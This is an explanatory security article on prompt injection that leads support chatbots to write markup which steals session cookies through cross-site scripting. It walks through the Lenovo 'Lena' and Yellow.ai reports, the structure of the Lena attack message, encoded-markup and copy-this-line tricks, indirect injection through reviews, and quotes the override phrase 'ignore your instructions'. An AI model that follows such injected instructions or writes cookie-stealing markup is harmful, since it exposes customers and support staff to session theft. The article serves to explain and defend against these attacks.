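# Prompt injection that steals session cookies through customer-support chat widgets

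## Chat widgets, session cookies and cross-site scripting

A chat widget is a chat box that a website embeds in its pages, usually in a bottom corner, so that visitors can ask questions. An outside vendor often supplies it. In many widgets, a language model now writes the first replies, and a human support agent takes over when the model cannot resolve the question.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. In this attack, an outsider uses it to make a support chatbot write an answer containing markup that a browser runs as code. The code sends the attacker the session cookie of whoever has the conversation open. A session cookie is the data that shows a website that a browser is already logged in. The victim is often a support agent, whose login gives access to many other customers' conversations.

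Scripts that steal cookies were a familiar problem in web security before language models, and so were the protections against them. The new element is that an attacker can reach the page through the model, whose output developers may well trust even if they would never trust text from a stranger.

### One message through a shop

Larkfield is an invented online shop that sells kettles. Its website embeds a chat widget from an outside vendor. Ines, a customer, has logged in to check an order and types into the widget: "Does the steel kettle work on an induction hob?"

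The widget is a program that the shop's page loads from the vendor. It draws the chat box, sends Ines's messages out and puts the answers into the page. It needs its own session, separate from her shop login, to keep track of her conversation. Intercom, a large vendor of customer-service software, describes a session cookie for its widget that belongs to the shop's domain, lasts a week from the last logged-in contact, and lets the visitor return to earlier conversations.

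The vendor does not automatically learn who Ines is. With Zendesk, another large vendor, the shop's server can confirm a customer's identity by issuing a signed token that contains a customer number. Zendesk then checks the token. A visitor without a token can still chat, so an attacker usually doesn't need an account at the shop. Such a visitor can also type in somebody else's email address.

The browser sends the message to a server. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins found on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. Ten of the plugins work on any website and send the message to the plugin vendor's server, which passes it to the company that runs the language model. The other seven are for WordPress, a system for building websites, and with these the site's own server contacts the model company directly. The study left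 out Zendesk, Intercom and similar platforms, so its counts describe mostly small sites.

The model also needs the earlier messages. Some plugins keep them on the site's or the vendor's server, and some use storage at the model company. Eight of the 17 plugins keep part or all of the history in the visitor's browser, which sends it with every new message. Larkfield's vendor keeps the history on its own server.

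That server now assembles the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, Ines's question and perhaps a passage from the product page. The model returns the answer that the steel kettle works on induction. Such answers often include formatting. In Intercom's *Start a conversation with Fin*, which documents how to connect other software to its chatbot, the default format for replies is HTML, the markup language of web pages. The alternative is Markdown, a simpler notation for formatting such as bold type and links. Markup in a chatbot's answer is therefore normal, and a site that refused all of it would lose its links and lists.

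The widget then renders the answer, turning the text and any markup in it into what Ines sees on her screen. The vendor also keeps a copy of the exchange. According to Zendesk's *Understanding AI agent tickets for AI agent only conversations* ("AI agent" is the company's term for a chatbot), the customer's first message creates a ticket, a record in the software that support agents use. Support agents can read the ticket while the chatbot is still answering, and those with permission can take over the conversation at any point.

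Until October 2025, support agents could not see conversations that the chatbot handled alone, which Zendesk kept as transcripts for 30 days (Zendesk, 2025). These conversations now become tickets, and since May 2026 most customers cannot turn this off. Zendesk adjusted existing ticket lists to leave these tickets out, so a support agent can open such a conversation but will not necessarily come across it.

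Ines next asks for a human, which triggers the handoff, the transfer of the conversation and its history from the chatbot to a support agent. What the agent receives depends on the vendor. Zendesk provides the full history, including any greeting that came before the customer's first message. According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, Fin by default writes a summary and attaches it to a new conversation as an internal note when it runs in Intercom's own support software. The agent may then start by reading this summary, which the model wrote and the customer never saw.

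Tom, a support agent at Larkfield, logged in at the start of his shift to the agent console, the web application in which support agents read and answer conversations. When he opens Ines's conversation, his browser renders the stored text, so the same answer is rendered a second time, in another person's browser. The console may use quite different code from the widget, so it may not handle markup safely even if the widget does.

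| Point on the path | Who is logged in | What that login opens |
|---|---|---|
| Shop page in Ines's browser | Ines, to her shop account | Her orders and address |
| Widget on the same page | Ines, or an anonymous visitor | That visitor's own conversations |
| Vendor's server and language model | Nobody with a browser | Nothing a script in a page could take |
| Stored conversation, before and during handoff | Nobody, until someone opens it | Nothing yet |
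| Agent console in Tom's browser | Tom, as an employee | The conversations of every customer he may serve |

### What a login leaves behind in the browser

The web's basic protocol, HTTP, is stateless. The *Session Management Cheat Sheet* explains that this means each request and response is independent of the others. After Tom logs in to the console with his password, nothing in the protocol connects his next click with that login. The console could ask for his password at every click, but people look for workarounds when they have to keep logging in. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, gives this as a reason to prefer sessions.

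So the server issues a session token. Right after login it generates a secret value and gives it to the browser, and from then on it accepts that value in place of the password. The usual carrier is a cookie. Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), in *Cookies*, the specification for how browsers and servers handle them, show the exchange in two lines. The server's response includes

`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`

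and every later request from that browser to that server includes

`Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`

The browser attaches the second line automatically. The number has no meaning of its own; the server uses it to look up a record with Tom's name and permissions. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves internet standards, approved this specification in December 2025 to replace the older one (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025).

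An attacker has practically no chance of guessing such a number. NIST requires it to be at least 64 bits long and to come from an approved random generator. The example above has 16 hexadecimal digits of four bits each, for a total of 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values. But anyone who copies the number can continue the session, because possession is the only requirement. NIST calls a secret used this way a bearer token. If an attacker puts Tom's cookie into another browser, the console receives the same number and finds the same record. Encrypting the cookie's contents does not help here, Bingler and colleagues note, because the attacker can copy the whole encrypted cookie without reading it.

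A second factor, such as a code from a phone, does not help either. Tom entered that code at login, before the console issued the token, so an attacker who has the token skips the login checks. The *Session Management Cheat Sheet* describes the token as temporarily equivalent to the strongest login method the application uses, even if that is a one-time password or a fingerprint.

A stolen session cookie works only temporarily, because sessions time out and a proper logout ends them. A server can also require the password again before a sensitive change. NIST mentions an emerging technique, device-bound session credentials, in which the browser proves that it holds a key, so a copied cookie alone is not enough. If a site uses none of these measures, a copied cookie works for as long as the session lasts. Bingler and colleagues consider two weeks a reasonable expiry for a typical session identifier.

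### When a page runs a stranger's text

The attacker still has to get at the cookie, which sits in Tom's browser. Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a way in. MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, from a reference site for web developers, defines it as getting a site to execute malicious code as though it were part of the site. The code can then do whatever the site's own code can do. The name is a poor fit, as OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* admits. It comes from early versions of the attack that stole data across sites, and it now covers the injection of basically any content. (OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security.)

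According to MDN, cross-site scripting requires a site to accept input that an attacker could have written and to put that input into a page without making sure that the browser will not execute it.

A harmless case shows the second mistake. Larkfield has a search box, and its results page repeats the visitor's words after "You searched for". Suppose someone searches for

`<b>kettle</b>`

where the letters in angle brackets are HTML for "start bold type" and "end bold type". A careful page shows exactly those characters, brackets and all. A careless page shows the word **kettle** in bold, with no brackets. The visitor typed the same thing both times. In the second case the browser took it as part of the page's own markup. Bold type hurts nobody, but HTML can also carry scripts, and a page that lets a stranger set bold type in this way may let the stranger run a script too.

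One word in a site's code can determine how the browser treats a string. The *Cross Site Scripting (XSS) tutorial* contrasts two standard ways for a script to put a string into a page: `textContent`, which creates plain text, and `innerHTML`, which parses the string as HTML. Developers of chat widgets face this choice because the widgets add each new answer to a page that is already open.

Banning angle brackets would be a crude fix because it would also damage harmless text. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for XSS in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a chat user who types the heart "<3", which would lose its bracket. Output encoding preserves the heart by converting the bracket into a code that the browser displays as a bracket but does not interpret as markup. Sanitisation removes the dangerous parts of markup and leaves the harmless formatting, so it suits answers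 that need links and bold type.

MITRE distinguishes forms of XSS by how the attacker's text reaches the page. In reflected XSS, the server takes the text from a request and returns it in the immediate response, as Larkfield's vulnerable search page does. The text affects only the browser that made the request, so the attacker has to lure a victim into making it, for instance with a prepared link. In stored XSS, the server saves the text in a database, a message forum or a log and later includes it in a page. The attacker can submit the text once, and it runs for each person who opens that page. Both forms have the same consequences. According to MITRE, the most common attack discloses cookies that contain session information, and the danger is greater when the victim has administrator privileges.

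A chatbot's answer goes straight back to the person who typed the question, which resembles the reflected form, and also into the stored conversation, which Tom may open an hour later. The page doesn't have to display the attacker's own words in either case, because the markup can come from the model's answer. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, describes a case in which a crafted prompt leads the model to return a script, the application does not sanitise it, and the script runs in a victim's browser. A site that encodes everything its customers type can still be vulnerable if it inserts the chatbot's answers without encoding them.

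### The conditions of the attack

For someone to steal Tom's session cookie through Larkfield's chat, five things have to hold together.

1. **The model writes markup.** The attacker has to get suitable markup into an answer, either by typing the request into the chat (direct prompt injection) or by planting it in other content that the model reads, such as a product review (indirect prompt injection).

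2. **The page renders it as code.** Had the widget or the console encoded the answer, Tom would see some odd characters and nothing would run. The two can differ, so each needs its own check.

3. **The code runs where a valuable session is reachable.** Browsers keep one site's code away from another's by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in an address, and a site can hide a cookie from scripts with a setting called HttpOnly. Intercom says it cannot use that setting for its widget's cookies, because its own script has to read them. Those cookies are not the shop's login, however, and still less Tom's.

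4. **Data can leave.** The code has to get the cookie's value to a server the attacker controls, and a site can restrict which servers its pages may contact. Even if nothing gets out, a script in Tom's console may still be able to act there under his login, which is a serious attack but a different one from stealing the cookie.

5. **Someone other than the attacker opens the conversation.** An attacker who runs a script in their own chat window gets their own cookie, which they had already. The theft needs Tom, or another customer, to load the same conversation. For the same reason, a demonstration in which a chatbot's answer runs code in the tester's own browser establishes the first two conditions and leaves the other three open.

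## The Lenovo and Yellow.ai reports, step by step

In August 2025 Cybernews, a news site that runs its own security tests, described an attack that would meet all five conditions. The target was Lena, the chatbot on computer maker Lenovo's website. According to *Lenovo "Lena" AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), a single message of about 400 characters made Lena write an answer that sent session cookies to an outside server, first from the browser of the person chatting and then from the browser of the support agent who took over. A month later Cybernews reported nearly the same thing about Yellow.ai, a company that sells chatbots to other businesses.

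Lenovo confirmed a cross-site scripting flaw and fixed it. The evidence for the part about the support agent is much thinner.

### The message to Lena

The message began with an ordinary request for the specifications of a laptop, the IdeaPad 5 Pro. It then asked for the answer in HTML, plain text and JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange structured data), in the order that Lenovo's server expected. Next it supplied HTML for an image whose address did not exist. When the image failed to load, this HTML would make the browser send a request to the attacker's server, with all the cookie data in the request's address. The message ended with a demand that Lena show the image, and a claim that it was important for the customer's decision.

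The broken image triggers a script that comes with it. A browser loads images as soon as it draws a page, without waiting for a click, and an image with no real address fails every time. That failure runs the script, which, unlike an image alone, can read any cookie that the site leaves open to scripts.

Cybernews explains the request for several formats less clearly. It says the order made the web server execute the HTML correctly. Given the rest of the chain, it seems likelier that Lenovo's software expected each answer from the model in a fixed structure, with an HTML version for display, and passed on any answer with that structure. Either way, the page treated the model's HTML as markup when it could have shown it as text.

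It's unclear whether the closing insistence mattered. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot* takes it as a sign that Lena had some guardrails, which the researchers overcame by being pushy. But Cybernews doesn't report testing the prompt without it, so Lena might have complied anyway.

After that, the answer follows much the same path as Ines's question about the kettle:

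1. Lena writes the answer, with the image and its instruction in it.
2. Lenovo's server saves the answer in the conversation history. When the user's browser loads it, the image fails and the browser sends out the user's cookies.
3. The attacker asks for a human. A support agent opens the conversation, the agent's browser loads the saved answer, and the image fails again.
4. The attacker's server receives a request with the support agent's cookies, which the attacker may be able to use to take over that agent's session.

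The researchers found the flaw on July 22, 2025 and told Lenovo the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious code*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on August 6 and had mitigated the flaw by August 18. Cybernews published its findings that day, according to the date in *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. So the flaw may have stayed open for almost four weeks after Lenovo first heard of it. Cybernews does not say how long the flaw had existed before the researchers found it.

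The report says that Lenovo failed to protect itself "despite being aware of these flaws". In context, "these flaws" refers to the general weaknesses of chatbots, such as a tendency to make things up and vulnerability to prompt injection. Cybernews gives no evidence that Lenovo knew about this particular flaw before July 22.

Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) prints Lenovo's statement in full. The company says that a third-party researcher told it about a cross-site scripting vulnerability in a chatbot, and that it assessed the risk and took corrective action. It thanks the researchers for a disclosure that let it "deploy a solution without putting our customers at risk". The statement confirms that the flaw existed, but it does not describe the fix or mention cookies or support agents, so it does not confirm what Cybernews says about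 the handoff. ITPro asked Lenovo for comment and had no reply by publication.

### Whose cookies did the researchers capture?

News reports differ on whose cookies the researchers obtained. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* reports that they obtained cookies from human support agents, "essentially taking over their accounts". (The same article gives the message's length as 400 words, while Cybernews gives it as 400 characters.) Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, likewise writes that the flaw allowed the researchers to hijack support agents' cookies. CPO Magazine instead reports that the researchers demonstrated the theft of a website user's cookies, and that a malicious attacker could then have asked for a support agent and stolen the agent's cookies too.

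Cybernews's wording allows both readings. It reports that the message was enough to get active session cookies out of Lenovo, which sounds like something that happened. The researchers say of the handoff that "you're getting their session cookies as well", which could be a result or a prediction. The step-by-step chain is in the present tense throughout, like a set of instructions. The wording is weaker for what comes after the theft. With the stolen cookie "it is possible" to log in as the support agent, and someone who did so "could potentially" read other customers' chats. The researchers don't say that they logged in.

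The report also leaves out details that would settle the matter. It doesn't name a captured cookie, say which site the cookie belonged to, or say that a Lenovo employee ever opened the test conversation. If an employee did open it, the researchers' server should have received a second request after the handoff, from a different browser and with different cookies, but the report doesn't describe one.

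There is good evidence that Lena's answer ran as code in the researchers' own browser, and Lenovo's confirmation of a cross-site scripting flaw directly supports this. There is fairly good evidence that the code sent cookies out from that browser. The code plausibly also ran in a support agent's browser, and Cybernews may well have seen it happen, but the report doesn't document it. The researchers inferred that logging in with a support agent's cookie would work.

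This gap matters more when the chat window and the agent console are separate programs, as they are at Larkfield. Someone who tested the widget there and captured a visitor's cookie would have learned very little about Tom's cookie. For the attack on Lenovo's support agents to work as Cybernews describes, the console must have run the saved HTML and let the script read a useful login cookie. Both are common mistakes, but a test in the visitor's window doesn't show whether the console has either one.

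The vagueness may have an innocent explanation. Capturing a support agent's cookie on a live website means taking a working login from an employee who never agreed to the test. Some researchers would stop before that point and describe the rest as what would follow.

### Code in a browser and code on a server

Beyond cookie theft, Cybernews reports that Lena could run unauthorised scripts on "corporate machines", and that the format trick got the web server to execute the code. It adds that an attacker might be able to run system commands, install backdoors and move to other computers in the company's network. The researchers say of these last possibilities, "We didn't attempt any of this."

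TechRadar includes that caveat, but Security Boulevard omits it and reports in its opening sentence that the researchers found it surprisingly easy to enable hackers to move through corporate networks and install backdoors.

The report confuses the server that stores a message with the computer that displays it. If the same answer were in one of Larkfield's conversations, the vendor's server would store it as a string of characters, just as it stores the sentence about induction hobs. When Tom opened the conversation, the server would send those characters to his browser, which would run them. Tom's laptop belongs to Larkfield, so "corporate machines" would be accurate in a narrow sense, but the server would not have executed anything.

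Browsers also limit what a page's script can do. A script in Tom's console can read and change what the console shows him, and it can send requests that the console's server will treat as his. It cannot open files or start programs on his laptop, or run commands on the server, unless the attacker has a second weakness to exploit. For the laptop, this could be a flaw in the browser. For the server, it could be a program that executes text in stored conversations, or a console function that lets support agents start jobs on the server. Lenovo's systems may have had such a weakness, but Cybernews reports no sign of one.

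Code running in the browser is enough to cause most of the other harms that Cybernews lists. It could change what support agents see, record what they type into the page, send them to a fake login page, or take or alter data in the support system. Cybernews also lists a pop-up urging the agent to download a fake update, which could give the attacker a route from the browser to the laptop, but only if the agent falls for it.

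The flaw is still serious, because a script that acts under a support agent's login can do a lot of damage without running system commands. But a company that took the report literally might search its servers for backdoors and overlook the console, where the code would have run.

### What Lena ran on

Accounts also differ on the software behind Lena. Cybernews reports that Lena ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. TechRadar and Fisher call it ChatGPT-powered, which probably means the same thing, since GPT-4 is one of the models that have powered ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product. Willing (2025), in *Yellow.ai's Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, names Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own chatbots.

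These statements are compatible, because a company can build a chatbot with Microsoft's tool and have an OpenAI model write the answers. But Willing gives no source for the Copilot Studio claim, and Cybernews's report on Lena does not mention Microsoft.

Microsoft's own publications clearly show that Lenovo was a large customer, which makes Willing's claim believable, but the claim remains unconfirmed. *Lenovo increases support agent productivity by 15% with Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2024) describes an AI chat service for customers of Lenovo's Premier Support, which serves businesses. The service runs on two Microsoft customer-service products that include Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The article does not name Lena, and Lenovo may run more than one chatbot. A post by a Microsoft employee, ToddMinor (2026), reports that Lenovo adopted Copilot Studio across the whole company, but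 the context is a training programme for 30,000 employees.

The question has some practical importance because the answer could show who wrote the code that put Lena's HTML into the page. If Lenovo wrote it, the flaw was probably Lenovo's alone, but if it came with a Microsoft product, other customers of that product may have had the same flaw. Cybernews attributes the vulnerabilities to Lenovo's implementation, which suggests that Lenovo wrote the code. This is weak evidence, though, because the report does not say which company's code displayed the answers.

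### Yellow.ai's chatbot

The Yellow.ai report looked more serious than the Lenovo one because a flaw in a chatbot vendor's product could affect many companies at once. Willing reported on September 17, 2025 that Cybernews researchers had tricked Yellow.ai's own chatbot into generating HTML and JavaScript that could be used for cross-site scripting. She writes that Sony, Hyundai, Domino's and Logitech all use the company's platform for customer support, but the researchers said it was unclear whether the chatbots of Yellow.ai's clients had the same weakness.

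According to Daily Security Review's *Security Flaw in Yellow.ai Chatbot Allowed Cookie Theft and Account Hijacking*, a few simple prompts got the chatbot to answer in HTML, and the system stored the answer in the conversation history. When a support agent later opened the conversation, the agent's browser ran the code and sent session cookies to the attacker's server. SC Media's shorter *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* says the code takes the user's own cookies first and the support agent's after the handoff, as with Lena.

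Willing quotes Cybernews's list of faults in Yellow.ai's chatbot: poor sanitisation of inputs and outputs, a web server that did not verify what the chatbot produced, unverified code, and content from arbitrary web addresses. The same list appears, phrase for phrase, in the report on Lena. Both systems may have had the same faults, but a reused list is poor evidence of what the researchers saw in the second system. The accounts of Yellow.ai are also no clearer than the Lenovo report about whether an actual support agent opened the conversation.

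Yellow.ai did not acknowledge the disclosure but did fix the flaw, according to Willing. Daily Security Review adds that code written by the chatbot now appears as plain text. The model can still write harmful markup, which is the first condition of the attack, but the page no longer runs it, which removes the second condition, at least in the widget. Daily Security Review concludes that some risk remains because the chatbot will still explain how to produce harmful code. That is a separate problem, since code displayed as text does not steal cookies. Neither account mentions whether Yellow.ai made the same change in its agent console, which displays the stored answer a second time.

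After Willing's article appeared, Yellow.ai told the outlet that the researchers had attacked an experimental demo widget on the company's website, and that its production systems have different security configurations.

In its reply, Yellow.ai disputes how far the code could have reached, but not that it ran. That could be a good answer if the demo has no support agents, so that only the attacker would open the conversation, or if the people who read it have logins that give no access to customer data. But Yellow.ai doesn't say that either is true, which settings differ in production, or whether the demo and the product share the code that displays answers. A chat box on a software company's public website could easily pass visitors on to real employees.

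Yellow.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP) Policy* makes a similar distinction. It covers only cloud.yellow.ai and places the company's other subdomains out of scope, although it encourages researchers to report critical findings on them. This is consistent with the company's claim that its website is separate from the product, but it does not show how the product handles markup. The public details of the Yellow.ai report show that a chatbot vendor's own demo ran the model's output as code, but not that Sony's or Domino's support agents were ever exposed.

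### Does "reflected" fit?

The researchers called the Yellow.ai flaw reflected cross-site scripting and said it lets an attacker steal the cookies of a support agent's account. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a reflected attack affects only the browser that made the request, which in a chat is the attacker's own.

Two entries from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, illustrate the difference between reflected and stored flaws. *CVE-2025-46350* (2025) describes a reflected flaw in YesWiki, a program for running wikis. The attacker must get a logged-in user to click a malicious link, and can then steal that user's cookies. *CVE-2025-8349* (2025) describes a stored flaw in Tawk Live Chat. The attacker uploads a PDF containing a script through the chatbot, the application keeps the file, and the script runs in the browsers of other users who later open the file. The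 Tawk attack doesn't need a language model to write anything, but it otherwise closely resembles the chain that Daily Security Review gives for Yellow.ai. By that description, the Yellow.ai flaw was also stored.

Cybernews may have chosen the wrong word, naming the flaw after what a tester sees first. Or the word may be accurate, and the researchers tested only whether the answer to their prompt would run in their own browser, then inferred that the same would happen in the support agent's. It is unclear from the accounts which explanation is right. If it is the second, the Yellow.ai case establishes only the first two of the five conditions.

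A truly reflected version of the flaw could still harm someone other than the attacker if a link could open the chat and send the attacker's prompt from the victim's browser. No account of the Yellow.ai flaw describes such a link. In all of them, the attack depends on the support agent opening the conversation.

### Did criminals use either flaw?

No public evidence shows that attackers exploited either flaw. Fisher writes that nothing suggests bad actors accessed any customer data at Lenovo, but CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether malicious hackers exploited the flaw before the researchers reported it. For Yellow.ai, the accounts describe what an attacker could have done and name no victims.

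Lenovo is in a better position to know than any of these writers. This kind of attack leaves its markup in the stored conversation, so the company could have searched any old chats it still had for images with scripts attached. Lenovo said in its statement that it had assessed the risk, but did not mention such a search. Its assurance about customers also does not cover employees, whose logins were the more valuable target.

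On the public evidence, only the researchers who reported the attack on Lena ever ran it. The OECD's entry could mislead readers about this because it classifies the Lenovo case as an "AI incident", a label that implies actual harm. The reasons given in the entry were generated by software. For TechRadar's article, the generated text refers to actual exploitation. For another article about the same Cybernews report, the label is the milder "hazard", with the stated reason that the article does not specify any breach. The OECD warns against treating the monitor's contents as its official view.

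## What the language model contributes to the attack

Yellow.ai fixed its flaw by changing how the page displays the chatbot's answers. If that fix is enough, it is unclear how much the language model matters to the attack, or whether "prompt injection" is the right name for it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Larkfield's vendor sends the model a text that mixes the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) with customers' messages and product pages. Prompt injection works because models cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read.

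In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat, whereas in an indirect one, the attacker puts them in other text that the model will read. For example, someone could post a review of the steel kettle that includes an instruction to the chatbot. When Ines asks an ordinary question, the vendor's server adds the review to the model's input, and the model follows the reviewer's instruction in its answer.

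Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves the company that provides the model and a user who wants to get round that company's rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection also involves a developer who built an application on the model. The attacker works against the developer's intentions, and the instruction may look harmless. In their example, a request to print the number 10 could do damage in an application that acts on the output.

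A request for an HTML image is harmless in the same way. Web developers routinely ask models for HTML, and no provider would want to forbid it. The request becomes dangerous only because Larkfield's page might run the answer, and the model can't inspect the page. So a model could resist every known jailbreak and still write the markup.

### The model never has the cookie

Security Boulevard reported that it was easy to steer Lena to "hand over active session cookies". The Cybernews report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes the chatbot as "spilling" them. Both phrases suggest that Lena had the cookies and that a clever message got the chatbot to disclose them.

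The vendor has no reason to include Tom's session cookie in the text sent to the model, so if an attacker asked Larkfield's chatbot for it, the model could only refuse or make one up.

The model's answer in the attack contains no cookie either, only code that looks for one in whichever browser opens the conversation. The model may even have written it before Tom logged in, when his cookie did not yet exist.

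Chatbots can reveal secrets that are in their input, such as the system prompt, so it makes sense to train a model to keep its system prompt confidential. Similar training would not protect the session cookie, because the cookie is not in the model's input. A developer who took the news reports literally might add "never reveal session cookies" to the chatbot's instructions, but this would at best make the model wary of messages that mention cookies.

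### The argument that this is ordinary XSS

One can argue from this that the attack is plain cross-site scripting, with the model as a conduit:

1. A page has an XSS flaw if it inserts text that an outsider could have influenced, without making sure that the browser won't execute it.
2. An outsider can influence a chatbot's answers, by typing into the chat or by planting text that the model reads.
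3. The page inserted such an answer without that precaution.
4. If the page had taken the precaution, nothing would have run, whatever the model wrote.

Therefore the flaw is in the page, and the model only carried the attacker's text to it.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examine eight kinds of web attack that can pass through a language model and conclude that the model "usually does not create the underlying vulnerability itself". For XSS, they attribute the flaw to the unsafe rendering of untrusted content. OWASP says that because a prompt can control the model's output, passing that output on resembles giving users indirect access to additional functions. It classifies the problem as improper output handling and lists exposure to indirect prompt injection only among the conditions that can increase the impact.

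The first premise is slightly wider than the usual definition of XSS, which concerns input that an attacker could have *written*. The main reply starts from this difference. According to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), attackers inject code directly into ordinary websites, while in systems built on language models, the model produces the code. The page may therefore receive markup that no customer typed.

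Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give an example from the chat service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The attacker encoded the markup as a string of letters and digits, then asked the model to decode it and return only the result. The message contained no HTML tags, so a filter that searched users' messages for them would have found nothing. The model's answer did contain tags, and the chat page ran it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) uses the same case to argue that traditional protections fail because input validation checks what the user typed but not what the AI wrote.

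The paper's claim about input validation seems right, but it goes too far in saying that Content Security Policy, a site's instruction to the browser on which scripts may run, treats AI-written content as trusted. The policy either blocks or allows scripts written directly into the page, regardless of whether they came from a customer or a model.

The reply does not refute any of the four premises, because encoding the answer when it is displayed would also have stopped the DeepSeek attack. But the attack confirms that checking customers' messages alone is not enough, which the word "ordinary" can obscure.

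The claim that the markup was "produced by the model itself" is also somewhat overstated, because both attack messages supplied it. The DeepSeek message contained the markup in encoded form, and the message to Lena included the HTML for its image openly. Current models could surely produce such code from a plain-language description, given how much web code they write, but neither attack required them to.

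### Taking the model away

If the model is only a conduit, similar attacks should work without one. Two flaws from 2026 show that they do.

ChatterMate is software for building chatbots without programming. According to *CVE-2026-24399* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, versions up to 1.0.8 accepted HTML or JavaScript as chat input and executed it in the browser, where it could access cookies and other stored tokens. The entry doesn't mention prompt injection or suggest that an attacker had to manipulate the model. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.9.

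Severity ratings for this flaw differ widely. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026), another vulnerability record, lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from GitHub, which issued the entry, and 5.4 from the US National Vulnerability Database. GitHub's score is based on an attacker who needs no account and could expose a lot of confidential data, while the national database's score is based on an attacker with a basic account and limited exposure. Neither description makes clear whose browser would run the code, which one would need to know to judge the risk to support agents. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of January 2026.

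WPBot, a chatbot plugin for WordPress, is a closer match for the attack on Tom. The security company Wordfence found that anonymous visitors could store scripts through the field that receives conversations for saving. According to Wordfence's *WPBot &lt;= 8.4.9* (2026), saving requires a special code, but the plugin prints that code on every public page of the site. ProjectDiscovery's *CVE-2026-13731* (2026) adds that the script runs when an administrator views the saved chats.

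An attacker could send WPBot a made-up conversation and wait for an employee to read it. The model wouldn't need to answer and could presumably be switched off. The plugin's makers released a fix in version 8.5.0, but that doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In September 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-83593* listed the same kind of flaw in the same field, in versions up to 8.7.3.

Exploiting other flaws does require the model. *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a September 2 security advisory from the website-building system Drupal, covers a chatbot module that did not sufficiently sanitise certain structured results (CVE-2026-84911). To exploit it, an attacker had to plant a prompt injection in the site's editorial content. Drupal rates the exploit as theoretical, possible only in uncommon configurations and dependent on administrator-level permissions. The threat is minor, because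 someone with those permissions can usually do plenty of harm without a chatbot. Still, a model that ignored the planted text would have stopped the attack.

A more worrying example is a Drupal module that analyses how well a page will do in search engines and AI tools. According to a July advisory (Drupal, 2026), the module sent the page's content, including readers' comments, to a language model. The module then converted the answer to HTML and stored it as a report for privileged users, without passing it through Drupal's usual filters. An instruction planted in a comment could make the model write markup that ran when a privileged user opened the report.

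As in a support-chat attack, a stranger writes something, a model processes it, and an employee with a valuable login opens the result. The comment may have been safe under the article, if Drupal's filters cleaned it there. Through the model, the commenter's text also reached a page that lacked those filters. A support agent who starts from a model-written summary of a conversation is in much the same position as the reader of that report.

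Drupal had dealt with related problems before. In December 2025, it warned that its AI module did not sufficiently filter model responses, and that attackers could exploit this through prompt injections in user-generated content (Drupal, 2025). OSV's *DRUPAL-CONTRIB-2026-054* (2026) covers a June 2026 flaw in the preview of model-generated HTML or Markdown. Four such advisories in nine months suggest that developers keep overlooking the need to filter model output, even on a platform with filters ready to use.

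At Genspark, an AI assistant that lets users choose between models, the attack's success depended on which model the attacker chose. The person who found the flaw asked the assistant to repeat a line of text exactly, as normal text rather than formatted as code. The line contained an image with a script attached. Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeated it, and the browser ran the script. The script ran again after a reload and when the finder opened the conversation through a share link in a private window. *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat* lists Gemini 3 Pro as a prerequisite and says other models, such as Claude, are less likely to comply. The post doesn't give the number of attempts for any model, so this comparison is more an impression than a measurement. Genspark fixed the flaw in December 2025.

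The Genspark message already contained the markup. The attack probably still needed the model because the page displayed the user's own message safely and the model's answer unsafely. The post doesn't say this, but there would have been little point in asking the model for an exact copy otherwise. The model copied the markup unchanged from a part of the page where the developers distrusted text to a part where they trusted it.

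The conduit argument is therefore right about the flaw but incomplete about how attackers reach it. Safe rendering would have stopped the attack in all of these cases. A model that always refused to write such markup would have helped at Genspark and Drupal, but not with WPBot and apparently not with ChatterMate. The flaw seems most accurately described as XSS, with prompt injection as one way of reaching it. A company told only about prompt injection may work on the chatbot's instructions and never check the page, while one told only about XSS may test the box where customers type, find it safe, and miss the chatbot's answers.

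### Forged histories

Kaya and colleagues' study of 17 chatbot plugins provides the best evidence of how hard it is to make a support chatbot do something its developer didn't intend. Eight of the plugins have a weakness that makes direct prompt injection much easier.

Programs that call a language model label each message with a role. The developer's instructions usually have the role "system", the customer's messages "user", and the model's own earlier answers "assistant". Results from outside tools, such as a web search, have the role "tool". Providers train their models to give system messages the most authority, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The model should not obey a customer who types "ignore your instructions", because user messages have less authority than system messages.

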